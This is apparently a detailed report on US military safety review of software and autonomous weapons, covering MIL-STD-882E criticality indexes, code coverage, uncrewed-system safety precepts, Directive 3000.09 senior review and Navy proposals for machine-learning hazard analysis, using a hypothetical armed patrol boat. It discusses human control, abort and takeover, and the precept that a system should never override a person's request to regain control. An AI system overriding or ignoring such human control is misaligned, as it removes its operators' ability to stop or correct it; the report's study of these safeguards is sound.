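Unused code may be harmless for years. Code left over from an earlier boat, for example, might contain a test mode that turns off obstacle detection, and a later change could accidentally make that mode reachable.

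The reviewer receives records of the code reviews, and the developer's programmers receive the defects to fix. Below index 1, this detailed analysis is not required, but the guide asks every programme to check its code against coding standards. At indexes 2 and 3, the developer must still link the code to its requirements and hold an acceptance review.

### Testing

Safety engineers review the test cases before the tests begin, then monitor the tests in person or through the results. At indexes 1 to 3, tests must show that software errors and abnormal conditions can't lead to the hazards engineers have identified. At indexes 1 and 2, they must also cover missing, invalid, out-of-range and near-zero inputs, as well as start-up with a fault already present. For the patrol boat, a tester might feed in a negative distance to an obstacle or restart the detector during a turn.

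If the developer uses simulations as evidence at those two indexes, it must validate the simulations against real hardware and data. Otherwise the simulated fishing boats might be much easier to detect than real ones.

The reviewer receives the test report, the record of failures and how the developer fixed them, and evidence of structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. The guide requires statement coverage at indexes 1 to 3, condition/decision coverage at indexes 1 and 2, and modified condition/decision coverage at index 1 only.

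### What code coverage proves

The patrol boat might have to stop when the rule "A and (B or C)" is true, where A means that the boat is moving, B that the camera reports an obstacle, and C that the radar reports one. Each condition can be true or false, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

Statement coverage only requires the tests to run every instruction at least once. A single test with the boat moving and the camera reporting an obstacle would run the instruction to stop. Condition/decision coverage requires each condition, and the result of the whole rule, to be true at least once and false at least once. Two tests are enough, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false. But if the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or" between the camera and radar conditions, both tests would still pass, and the boat would fail to stop for an obstacle that only the radar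 had found.

Modified condition/decision coverage also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the result by itself while the others stay the same. Four of the eight combinations are enough:

| Test | A: boat moving | B: camera reports obstacle | C: radar reports obstacle | Stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
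| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Only A differs between tests 1 and 2, and the result changes, so A affects the result by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. The number of combinations testers can skip grows quickly as rules get longer. Ten independent conditions have 1,024 combinations, but 11 tests can be enough.

These tests would catch the mistaken "and", because the boat would fail to stop in test 1. But they would miss a rule that stops the boat when exactly one of the two sensors reports an obstacle. All four tests would pass and the coverage would be complete, but the boat would carry on when both sensors reported an obstacle. The combination that exposes this fault is one of the four that the testers didn't have to try.

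Complete coverage therefore proves that the tests have exercised each condition and shown its separate effect on the decision. It doesn't prove that the code is correct for every combination of conditions, that the rule is the right one, or that the inputs are true. If the camera can't recognise a wooden boat at night, B is false, and the patrol boat runs the fishermen down even though the rule works as written. Coverage is even less informative about a neural network, whose behaviour doesn't depend on readable conditions like these.

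The guide partly compensates for this by requiring tests based on the requirements as well as on the code's structure. A tester working from the requirement "stop if either sensor reports an obstacle" would probably think to test what happens when both sensors report one at once.

### Later changes and reused software

After the system enters service, a safety representative should sit on the board that approves changes, and each change should require that person's signature. Safety engineers examine each proposed change for new hazards and new causes of existing ones. A change can also invalidate the reasoning for accepting an earlier risk. For example, if a new engine makes the patrol boat faster, the radar and cut-off may no longer have time to work, in which case the detector would return to category 1.

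The developer must analyse and test modified software according to its index before anyone can treat the hazard as under control. The developer then updates the hazard records and other affected documents. The reviewer receives an assessment of the change, the results of the repeat tests and a revised statement of risk.

Reused software is not exempt, even after years of service. The Department of Defense treats commercial products and code from earlier programmes as software under the standard, and it advises engineers to reconsider the control category when older software becomes part of a larger combination of systems. The joint guide requires a safety analysis when an old system changes if it has never had one.

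Suppose the obstacle detector came from a crewed ship, where it advised an officer who was already keeping a lookout. It was in category 4 there, which gives an index of 3 for a possible death, so the developer didn't have to analyse the code in detail. On the patrol boat, the same software controls the rudder with no one aboard, so its index is 1 and the developer must do that analysis. If the manufacturer won't release the code, the developer can't complete the analysis, and the programme must record a high risk or find another detector.

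### Does the index measure effort or safety?

The main criticism of this method is that its ratings measure how much work the developer has done, not how safe the software is. Engineers set the index from the severity and the control category, before they know how good the code is. A team of experienced engineers and a team that only filled in forms could both complete the same 53 tasks and satisfy the table. Neither the standard nor the guide has figures for how many mishaps the extra work at index 1 prevents.

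Defenders of the index can reply that, according to the Department of Defense, it is not an assessment of risk, and the tasks are the minimum needed to make one. The risk depends on what engineers find when they do those tasks. The department's example criteria grade a software defect by how many independent safeguards would remain to prevent a catastrophic or critical mishap. The risk is high with none left, serious with one, medium with two, and low with three. If testers found that the detector sometimes misses wooden boats and only the radar could then prevent a collision, the risk would be serious, even if the developer had completed every task perfectly.

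The alternative, giving software a failure probability, would often mean guessing for a new system. An official might still trust a figure of one in a million more than a list of unfinished tasks. The index at least gives a programme and its reviewers something they can agree on at the start and check at the end.

LaRue and Ruiz (2025), in *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, instead criticize MIL-STD-882E for giving too little detail about which analyses and remedies are needed at each risk level. They suggest borrowing methods for electrical and electronic systems from ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, though its risk levels don't match the military ones. The Pentagon's working group on MIL-STD-882E is also considering civilian standards, according to DeLuca and Vega. For software, the joint guide already provides much of the missing detail, as long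 as the contract includes it.

The defence is fairly convincing about how engineers handle a defect once they have found it, but weaker about defects they never find, because the control category determines how closely they examine the code. If a developer puts the patrol boat's detector in category 3 when the radar and the controller aren't independent, nobody has to analyse the code in detail, and the paperwork will still appear complete.

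## What must the rules for command and use provide?

Software that passes every test can still hurt someone if the wrong person controls it or nobody can stop it, so reviewers also examine the rules for commanding and using a system. The main US advice on those rules for uncrewed systems is the Department of Defense's guide to safety precepts, completed in August 2021. Armed systems must also satisfy Directive 3000.09, the Department's binding policy on autonomy in weapons.

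### The precepts and their standing

A safety precept is a short statement of how people should manage, design or operate an uncrewed system. The Department of Defense published the first set in 2007, in its *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition*. Six working groups from the services, industry and academia prepared the guide, and the Department encouraged programme managers to apply it. A Department briefing on the project emphasised "guidance vice direction", meaning advice instead of orders. The Department updated the guide in 2021 because it expected more complex vehicles, with more sensors and faster data processing, to push the limits of safe human control.

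The new edition has 36 precepts in three groups:

- nine programmatic precepts for managers, such as assessing reused and off-the-shelf parts for safety
- twelve operational precepts for the people who use the system, such as checking what state it is in before giving it a task
- fifteen design precepts for engineers, such as keeping safety-significant software separate from the rest

Rules for use often depend on the design. An operator can't abort a mission unless engineers have built a way to do it, so both the operational and the design precepts cover aborting.

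The Department intends the precepts as design guidance rather than fixed requirements, and programmes can adapt them or add their own. A programme should still consider all 36, record where it departs from them and why, and raise these departures at its first major review. If a departure adds to the system's risk, the programme should get approval from the official with authority to accept that risk. A precept binds a contractor only when the programme office writes a requirement based on it into the contract.

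The Department wanted this done early because many uncrewed systems had reached the field without an effective safety programme. They began as prototypes, and the services hurried to field them because troops found them valuable.

### Who may give the orders

The guide separates command from control. A person always holds command and decides who or what controls the system. The guide calls the controller the "control entity". It can be a person or software, but only a person counts as an "operator". For example, the officer in charge of the patrol boat might give control to a sailor at a console or to a navigation program, and can take it back at any time.

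The boat should carry out only valid commands from its current controller. Validity depends on the boat's mode as well as the sender, so an order to fire is invalid during maintenance even if it comes from the rightful operator. The boat should reject an invalid command, report it, and carry out a planned response, which may be to do nothing. The dangers the Department lists include an intruder taking over an uncrewed boat and ramming it into its host ship.

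Control can also fail when one operator hands the boat over to another. The first operator should keep control until the second has confirmed receiving all the data needed to run the boat. Otherwise, each might think the other is steering.

### States and modes

A mode is what people are using the system for, such as transit, training or maintenance. A state is the condition the system is in, such as "weapons armed". Whether a state is safe depends on the mode. An armed gun is acceptable when the patrol boat is engaging a target, but not when sailors are working on it at the pier.

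Safety engineers therefore have to examine combinations of modes and states, and the changes between them. A boat with six modes and ten states has 60 pairs to check, plus the changes between them. The boat should always start up in a known safe state and reject any command that would lead to a hazardous combination. The crew should also assume it is unsafe until they have verified that it is safe, especially if it has been out of sight or out of contact.

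After a serious failure, the system should move to a safe state that people have chosen in advance, but a suitable state can be hard to choose. The Department describes an uncrewed boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat entered its preset safe state, spinning in circles until it ran out of fuel. The Department suggests a remote shut-off switch could have been an alternative. Circling may be tolerable in open water, but it would be a poor choice in a crowded harbour.

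After a set time without radio contact, the patrol boat should go to a safe state, and the operator's display should report the lost link. The programme must choose the time and the state, and decide what happens to unfinished orders. In one of the Department's examples, a drone receives an order to fire just before its link fails. If contact returns, the drone and its weapons should be in the state its planners expected, so that the operator doesn't have to guess whether the order still stands.

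### Abort and takeover

The design precepts call for an abort function without exception, but under the operational precepts the operator should be able to abort the mission "if appropriate and feasible" and to take control "as appropriate and feasible".

The qualifier "feasible" is fairly easy to justify, because radio barely penetrates seawater, so nobody can steer a deeply submerged vehicle from shore by radio, and an enemy can jam the link to a surface boat. But under a separate precept, the system should never override human control or a person's request to regain it. Infeasibility can therefore excuse a boat's failure to stop if the signal never reached it, but not if its software ignored the signal.

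"Appropriate" is harder to interpret because the guide doesn't define it. A programme could argue that takeover is inappropriate because a person would react too slowly to help. Since the qualification is part of the precept, the programme might not consider this a departure or see a need for approval. A reviewer who wants the reasoning on record would have to ask for it.

For the abort function, the appendices suggest questions about the design:

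- Is the function separate from the artificial intelligence (AI) software, and does it need its own command path so that one failure can't disable both?
- Which activities does it stop? The boat's movement, its gun and its learning may each need an answer.
- Have testers shown that the boat reaches a safe state after an abort?
- Does the switch need two separate actions in a fixed order, to prevent accidents, and can an operator still complete them in time?
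- If a whole group of boats receives a stop command and one fails to act on it, can the operator stop that boat individually?

The reviewer would then check that the operating procedures name everyone who can order a ceasefire during live firing on a test range, since more than one person may need that power. Operators should know how to set alternative recovery points before or during a mission, in case the boat can't get home. If software is controlling the boat, operators also need a way to order it to abort. Training should cover all of these procedures.

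### Late arming

Crews should load and energise weapons as late as possible. The Forrestal fire, which began with a change of power supply, shows why.

A reviewer would look in the patrol boat's design for a verifiable way to keep electrical power from the firing circuit until someone intends to fire. The gun should also have at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent firing by itself. Arming and firing should require two different messages, each triggered by a separate action by the controller, and the boat should act on them only in the right order. Every weapon should have its own identifier and respond only to messages that contain it. Useful test evidence would show what happened when testers sent the messages in the wrong order or addressed them to another boat.

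The reviewer would check that the procedures state when the crew loads the gun, when the controller energises it, and who confirms its status. The precept's phrase "as late as possible" needs interpretation because, with nobody aboard, the crew probably has to load the gun before the boat leaves the pier, so only the energising can wait. The appendix gives no examples or further advice on this precept. The procedures should also cover a boat that comes back with unfired ammunition, particularly if its status display has failed. The people meeting the boat should treat it as unsafe until someone has verified that it is safe.

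### Who consents to a shot?

OSP-8, the precept on weapon release, allows a weapon to fire with either a person's consent to the shot or "control entity consent in conjunction with preconfigured criteria established or verified by the operator". A control entity can be software, so a program may give the final consent.

The criteria can include a location, a time, an event, or the system's successful change from one state to another. An operator could give the patrol boat an area, a two-hour period and a description of hostile craft, then let its software fire when all three matched. The operator can verify criteria written by someone else instead of writing them. In the Department's own example, launching the system can serve as authorisation to fire, so a person's last decision could come well before the shot.

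Other parts of the guide narrow this permission. A human must start the mission, and the Department prefers that humans, rather than autonomous systems, make firing decisions. An autonomous system should select and engage only targets that an authorised human has defined in advance. Target approval should expire after a time that suits the mission, and the system shouldn't choose new targets after an unexpected loss of communications or a critical fault. If an algorithm recommends a person as a target, the operator must make the final decision.

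The advice on AI is stricter and doesn't fit easily with OSP-8. The Department advises against AI control of the engage and fire functions, and the design appendix also rules it out for the systems that set off ordnance. Together, this advice and OSP-8 seem to let ordinary rule-based software give consent, but not a learned function. A learned recogniser could still largely determine whether the weapon fires, for example by labelling a fishing boat as hostile before a simple rule fires at it. The design appendix also advises that the arm and fire messages shouldn't both originate aboard the launching vehicle, which seems to rule out a program on the patrol boat that sends both.

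Public argument about such flexible wording has centred on Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, though some people believe a human must approve every shot. Developers must go through a very rigorous senior review or qualify for an exemption. Critics think this restrains too little. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) objected that the policy does nothing to curb the spread of autonomous weapons, and Klare's *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (2023) said the 2023 revision seemed designed to ease their deployment.

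Flexible wording has a military use because a crew facing a dozen incoming missiles may not have time to approve each shot. But when people consent in advance, they exercise their judgement by setting the criteria, so a mistake in the criteria can affect every shot that follows. Reviewers would need to examine the criteria for the patrol boat's gun as carefully as its code. They would also need to examine how an operator under pressure would enter or check those criteria.

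### Senior review under Directive 3000.09

The Department first issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it on 25 January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, called the new version the first major update. The 2021 guide is now slightly out of date because its precepts on weapon release and targets still cite numbered paragraphs of the cancelled 2012 text.

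The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

Autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, unless an exemption applies. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires these approvals:

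| When | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Before fielding | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |

A weapon that has passed both approvals must go through them again if a modification takes it outside what the officials approved. This can happen when its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

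The design and test results must show that a weapon meets the directive's standards. The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. It must be robust enough to minimise the chance and consequences of failure. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status, and switch functions on and off. Lawyers must also review the weapon. The same standards apply to weapons that are exempt from the senior review.

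There are four exemptions:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they engage equipment, not people
- weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, on the same two conditions
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic jamming

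The directive doesn't apply at all to unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator guides by hand.

Whether the patrol boat's gun needs the senior review depends on how it is used. If it shoots down attacking drones by itself while an operator supervises, it is probably exempt. If it searches for hostile boats and fires without anyone's approval, it needs the review. The gun is harder to classify if an operator approves "fast boats in this area" and leaves the software to find them. The programme could argue that the operator selected a specific group of targets, which would make the gun semi-autonomous. A critic could reply that the operator only described a group and the software selected the targets. In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* similarly questioned whether the definitions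 are precise enough for different kinds of target groups.

### Waivers and secrecy

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service. Breaking Defense (2023) described the waiver as covering most but not all aspects of the review.

It is hard to tell how often the review has happened. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense wrote that this could mean either that no programme had met the conditions or that any that did had received a waiver. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Department refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

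The directive calls for a written record, before formal development and again before fielding, when a programme claims an exemption. But Human Rights Watch found it unclear who decides whether a weapon needs the review. For the patrol boat, that decision would matter as much as the review, because a programme that called its gun semi-autonomous would avoid both senior approvals. Secrecy about enemy countermeasures is understandable, but the Department could publish the number of reviews, exemptions and waivers without revealing how any weapon works.

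### The version in force in late 2026

The directive's January 2023 text was still the latest version in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* noted that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. No replacement was publicly known by early October, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force, though the Department hasn't publicly confirmed this.

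The update may well loosen the rules. The memorandum, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Department would limit the danger if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement.

Suppliers also face this pressure. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the defence secretary ordered in January 2026 that AI vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. A Senate panel has since approved its own rules, but its approval doesn't make them law.

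### Where the safety board and the senior officials could disagree

Neither approval replaces the other, but much of the hazard analysis should serve both reviews. Both deal with unintended engagements, and the directive requires programmes to follow MIL-STD-882E.

| System | Senior review? | Navy weapon safety board? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed patrol boat | No | Probably not |
| Naval mine | No | Yes |
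| Patrol boat whose gun fires only at targets an operator has selected | No | Yes |
| Patrol boat whose gun defends it against drones while an operator supervises | No | Yes |
| Patrol boat whose gun selects and engages hostile boats by itself | Yes | Yes |

The WSESRB might be satisfied that the gun arms safely and that every task required for the software's index has been completed. The senior officials could still refuse approval if one operator had to supervise 20 boats and couldn't exercise real judgement over any of them.

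Conversely, the officials might approve the boat for development, and the board might later find that a single electrical fault could fire the gun. The officials' approval wouldn't close that finding, but the board may find it hard to sustain its objection once an under secretary and the Vice Chairman support the weapon.

Board members could also disagree about what the gun should do when it loses its radio link. The directive lets an engagement continue within the commander's limits of time and area, but members who follow the precepts might want the gun to go to a safe state much sooner. The precepts don't settle this, because they allow a target that an operator has already confirmed to remain approved until its authorisation expires, and the length of that period depends on the mission.

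The board's review matters more when a weapon is exempt or has a waiver. Joint rules still require a safety review for urgent wartime weapons, so the board might be the main independent body asking how the gun could hit the wrong target. Its members know a lot about fuzes, explosives and control software, but probably less about how an operator's judgement fails under pressure.

Even that review is changing for weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September 2026 that forbids the services to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The memo also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and allows interim approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. The ban on repeat reviews could save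 months of work. But if the Army had already cleared a counter-drone gun for its bases, the Navy would have to show that mounting it on a patrol boat was a different use. Otherwise, it would have to rely on the Army's review, which may not have considered a ship's radio transmitters or a gun returning to the pier still loaded.

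## Can machine learning pass a review written for ordinary code?

A weapon with a learned function can pass a US Navy safety review, but the code analysis required for the most dangerous software reveals little about how a trained network will behave. Navy researchers have proposed other tasks to address this, and the Air Force has drafted a revision of MIL-STD-882 that covers machine learning. Neither appears to have become a general requirement.

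### The case against index 1

NOSSA, which chairs the Navy's weapon safety board, paid for a study of the problem, *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021). Nagy and Sivapragasam wrote it with Loren Edwards, another engineer in Navy system safety.

If a function could kill someone and its software is in one of the two highest control categories, the software's index is 1, which requires code analysis and modified condition/decision coverage. The researchers argued that no existing method can analyse a trained system in this way, so a developer would probably never finish the required work.

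A tester who can't analyse the code might try every input instead. The researchers thought this was possible in theory for some kinds of machine learning and impossible for others, but far too slow even for small systems. For example, a black-and-white picture eight pixels wide and eight high has 2<sup>64</sup> possible versions, or about 18 billion billion. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take roughly 585,000 years, and the patrol boat's camera produces much larger pictures.

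The researchers concluded that, until better analysis exists, the most effective remedy is to give the learned function less control. They aimed for category 3, which would lower the index to 2.

### Why covering a network's code proves so little

Consider a toy version of the patrol boat's obstacle detector. It gives each object a number from 0 to 1 for heat and another for sharpness of outline. It multiplies each number by a weight fixed in training, adds the results, and orders a stop if the total is above 1. Suppose training could have produced either of two versions:

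| Object | Heat | Outline | Version 1 (weights 0.9 and 0.8) | Version 2 (weights 0.8 and 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel ship | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.70, stop | 1.70, stop |
| Empty water | 0 | 0 | 0, carry on | 0, carry on |
| Wooden boat | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.99, carry on | 1.05, stop |

The program contains one decision with one condition. The steel ship makes the condition true and the empty water makes it false, so those two tests give complete coverage, even by the strictest measure. Both versions pass, but Version 1 then runs down the wooden boat. A reviewer comparing the two programs would see identical code, because the weights are in a data file.

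A real network has the same problem on a larger scale. Its code mostly repeats a few lines that multiply, add and compare. Processing a single photograph can run those lines millions of times and produce both outcomes of the comparison. If engineers replaced every trained weight with a random number, the coverage report might look just as good.

### How far the argument holds

The researchers called the work probably impossible, but the toy example suggests that a developer can often complete the coverage task honestly and with little effort, without learning anything about the trained behaviour. That would be worse for the reviewer. A task reported as unfinished would at least send a high risk to the Assistant Secretary, but if the developer reports it as finished, that official may never hear of the gap. A reviewer would need to ask what the tests covered as well as how much.

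Code analysis still has some value because the detector depends on ordinary code that reads the camera, resizes the picture and loads the weights. A code review might find that a programmer had loaded last year's weights by mistake. Some learned functions are also easier to read than a neural network. A small decision tree consists of explicit rules with learned thresholds, so coverage testing would exercise each rule, though it wouldn't show that the thresholds were right.

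Moving the detector to index 2 solves less than the study implies, because the developer must still analyse the architecture and design. Nagy and Sivapragasam record that NOSSA itself asked what such analysis means when the developer has only a limited understanding of how the network works. The main benefit of category 3 is the independent protection, which could prevent a collision however the detector fails.

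This leaves the programme with three main options. It can add that protection, ask the Assistant Secretary to accept a high risk, or agree with the reviewers on different tasks for the learned part. The joint guide allows such tailoring, but according to the study there was no guidance on which tasks to substitute.

### Two robots and a mission planner

The team invented a system and began developing it, from diagrams to code, to find where existing methods fell short. They modelled its parts on research under way at several naval commands.

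In the scenario, two pickup trucks carry two identical delivery robots part of the way to one recipient. The robots walk the rest of the way, following waypoints from a mission planner that uses machine learning. Within a set range of the recipient, a switch transfers navigation to a neural network, which looks for the recipient's side profile in colour and infrared images. Both robots must arrive at the same moment because the recipient won't wait for a second package. The packages are hazardous, so delivering one to the wrong person is a catastrophic mishap. The scenario looks much like a coordinated missile strike, and the team called the network a "seeker".

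The team made the job difficult by including obstacles, thieves, people who resemble the recipient, and possible rain in the streets. Most of the training images and their backgrounds are synthetic. Another learned function keeps the robots synchronised by adjusting their speed and direction as they walk. The planner combines several methods, from simple statistical classifiers to groups of decision trees.

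Before analysing any of this, the team needed to decide which functions deserved special treatment. Its "AI Type" test gives a function one point for each of two criteria:

- Engineers build the algorithm from approximations, such as simulations, and not from an equation that accurately represents the physics.
- They build it from samples that cover only part of the full range of cases.

A function that scores one or two needs the extra analysis. The patrol boat's detector would score two if engineers trained it on photographs and simulated night scenes. A program that converts knots to metres per second would score zero.

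The test avoids arguments about what counts as artificial intelligence, but it also covers a lot of ordinary software. Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, gave the example of an algorithm that calculates a time from an average speed instead of the actual speeds. Plenty of conventional software does that, so a programme that applied the test literally might spend much of its effort justifying the use of averages.

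### The six recommendations

Recommendations 1 to 3 add columns to the functional hazard analysis. Recommendations 4 to 6 concern the more detailed analysis of each subsystem.

1. Score each safety-significant function with the AI Type test and record which algorithm it will use. For a deep network, check that there is enough training data and ask whether the developer considered an older, simpler method.
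2. Ask whether ordinary code could do the job, perhaps by dividing the data into smaller groups.
3. Justify the function's autonomy. Record whether a person or conventional technology could check it. If not, describe its weaknesses, its expected success rate and the source of its training data, and say whether outsiders will review the data and results.
4. Describe hazards in a table like the one for ordinary functions.
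5. Add a column that labels the focus of each task, and ask whether the training data prepares the algorithm for corrupted messages and other faulty inputs.
6. Ask how the developer gathered and organised the training data, and whether the inputs during training match those in service.

For the patrol boat, engineers following recommendation 5 might discover that the radar link sometimes delivers blank readings and that nobody trained the detector on them. Recommendations 2 and 3 could have a larger effect because engineers would address them before training anything. They might find that a simple radar rule can stop the boat and that the learned detector needs only an advisory role.

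The team found no gaps in how the existing hazard analysis identifies functions that matter for safety. The severity of a mishap and the software's degree of control don't depend on whether a programmer wrote the rules or a network learned them. For example, the patrol boat's function for stopping at obstacles gets the same index either way.

Devoid and Middendorf seem to disagree in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*. They work for A-P-T Research, a contractor that has developed its own safety process for machine learning, and they called it a mistake to think an ordinary software safety programme can deal with machine-learning components. They would add separate analyses of the training data, the model, its place in the wider system, and its operating domain (the conditions it is meant to work in). They worry mainly that software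 engineers may not know how to judge whether a dataset is valid.

The two positions are compatible, because the existing analysis can show that the obstacle detector could kill someone and still not reveal that its training pictures contained no wooden boats at night.

### What an invented system can show

The robots gave the team a system it could publish and examine down to the code, without waiting for a real weapon programme to reach the board. An invented system is enough to test whether engineers can fill in the tables and whether the questions make sense for different algorithms. It also shows fairly well that the ratings carry over, because that finding depends on logic rather than measured performance.

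The study can't show that the recommendations make weapons safer. The same team invented the system, its hazards and the method for finding them. It had no comparison group using the old method, and no real contractor trying to meet a deadline or protect its code. When the team published, it had finished analysing the designs but was still building the system.

The paper's worked example is also fairly easy. The team chose a simple classifier in the mission planner, with 17 inputs and five possible answers, to keep attention on the method. The seeker network is a harder test of the argument about code analysis, but the paper has no comparable example for it.

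### Fourteen tasks for a learned function

Nagy later turned this work into a proposed level of rigor for machine learning. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) identifies the original report as *Level of Rigor Tasks for AI Development*, dated 8 March 2022, which Nagy wrote for NOSSA at the Navy's China Lake laboratory. Two months later, Nagy publicly listed all fourteen tasks, and the development stages at which engineers would do them, in *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (2022).

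| Task | Subject | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decide whether the function is an AI Type | Requirements |
| 2 | Justify using AI | Requirements |
| 3 | Justify the level of autonomy | Requirements |
| 4 | Discuss good development practice | Requirements, architecture, testing |
| 5 | Compare the training set with mission priorities | Requirements, architecture, code |
| 6 | Check the ratios of important attributes in the data | Requirements, architecture, code |
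| 7 | Discuss how to generate or collect data | Requirements, architecture, code |
| 8 | Set aside test data | Requirements, testing |
| 9 | Set and check requirements for missing and sparse data | Requirements, algorithm design, testing |
| 10 | Count correct and incorrect classifications of each kind | Algorithm design, testing |
| 11 | Examine performance at different decision thresholds | Algorithm design, code, testing |
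| 12 | Balance fit to the training data against performance on new data | Algorithm design |
| 13 | Complete the subsystem hazard analysis | Algorithm design, code, testing |
| 14 | Discuss good practice for the chosen algorithm | Algorithm design, code, testing |

Most of the proposal concerns data, not code. For task 5, people who understand the mission rank the attributes that the algorithm should learn from. Engineers then rank the same attributes by how often they occur in the training data and calculate a score out of 10 for how well the two rankings match. Nagy thought it might be reasonable to expect a score above 5, or even 7.5. An example from the robot system scored 8.3.

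If the patrol boat's planners ranked a low wooden hull first but hardly any training pictures showed one, the score would fall and someone would probably notice. But the score measures the training set, not the network, which could still learn to rely on something irrelevant in the pictures, such as the colour of the water.

Task 6 uses two ratios, the share of attributes that are primary and the share of training examples that are primary. If the detector has 12 attributes, six of them primary, and 10,000 training examples, 8,000 of them primary, the ratios are 0.5 and 0.8. Engineers plot them on a grid that the project has already divided into green, yellow and red zones. In the green zone, the developer supplies evidence about the data and success rates. In the yellow zone, it must also explain how the function will cope with the unexpected. In the red zone, it must do all of this and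 explain how someone or something will supervise the function. Each project sets its own zones, so how demanding a green result is depends on where the project drew the boundaries.

For task 9, Nagy separated missing data from sparse data. A faulty sensor that reports a ship moving at 1,000 knots produces missing data, because the system should discard the value. A working radar with nothing in range produces sparse data. The developer sets requirements for how much training data of each kind to use and how often the algorithm should succeed with less important attributes. The developer then records the actual figures beside the requirements. For the patrol boat, these figures could show how well the detector works when salt has covered the camera.

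Task 8 calls for randomly chosen test data that the developers haven't seen. If real data is scarce, Nagy would reserve some or possibly all of it for testing and train on synthetic data.

A programme would choose one of five confidence levels. The highest applies every task at every recommended stage, while the lowest uses only tasks 1 to 4, which involve discussion and justification but no measurements. The second-highest level keeps all fourteen tasks but skips the coding stage. This is strange, because Nagy's paper has programmes calculate the actual data ratios at that stage. A programme could therefore set a requirement for its training set under task 6 and never check the finished set against it.

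Nagy recommended putting the first nine tasks in an AI development plan that the contractor must deliver, which would bind the contractor to them. No public Navy rule appears to require the plan or the fourteen tasks for every programme. The published descriptions also include no evidence that systems with better scores have fewer mishaps.

Nagy also acknowledged that even a well-designed training set can't prepare a model for every surprise in combat. Unanticipated inputs can make it fail radically, so he suggested that programmes consider guardrails.

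### What happened to the revision of MIL-STD-882?

In January 2021, Air Force Materiel Command drafted revision F of MIL-STD-882. According to Green, the cover letter called the existing standard's guidance on machine learning "woefully lacking" because the standard assumed deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input.

This explanation is only partly right. A frozen network will normally give the same answer to the same picture. It is harder for a reviewer to predict the network's answer to a new, slightly different picture.

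The draft included machine learning in the software safety process and defined some tasks for contractors. It also proposed an AI criticality matrix and an AI criticality index, both still under development. Their names suggest counterparts to the existing software matrix and index. If the NOSSA-funded study was right that severity and control don't change, the Department may not need a second matrix and could instead keep the current ratings and assign different tasks to learned functions.

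The next month, the Department decided to set up a joint working group to consider the future of the whole standard. Federal policy favours civilian standards where practical, so the group first looked for a civilian replacement. Hales reported that the group identified 31 possibilities and found only one worth evaluating in full, the industry standard GEIA-STD-0010. The group rejected it in December 2022 because, among other faults, it had no mandatory risk matrix, gave too little guidance on hazard analysis, and wasn't written in contractually binding language.

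According to Green, the possible updates in August 2023 included an enhanced functional hazard analysis, a level-of-rigor task for AI and a safety data management plan. The amendment the Department adopted a month later dealt mainly with civilian harm, and Hales listed no changes on machine learning. According to DeLuca and Vega, the Department still hadn't decided in October 2024 whether to issue revision F.

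The Department doesn't appear to have issued revision F. AEDC was still citing MIL-STD-882E in May 2026, and *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E*, a page in EverySpec's private library of military standards, lists E as active and shows no later version. The "woefully lacking" guidance therefore seems to be in force, and the AI index is not binding.

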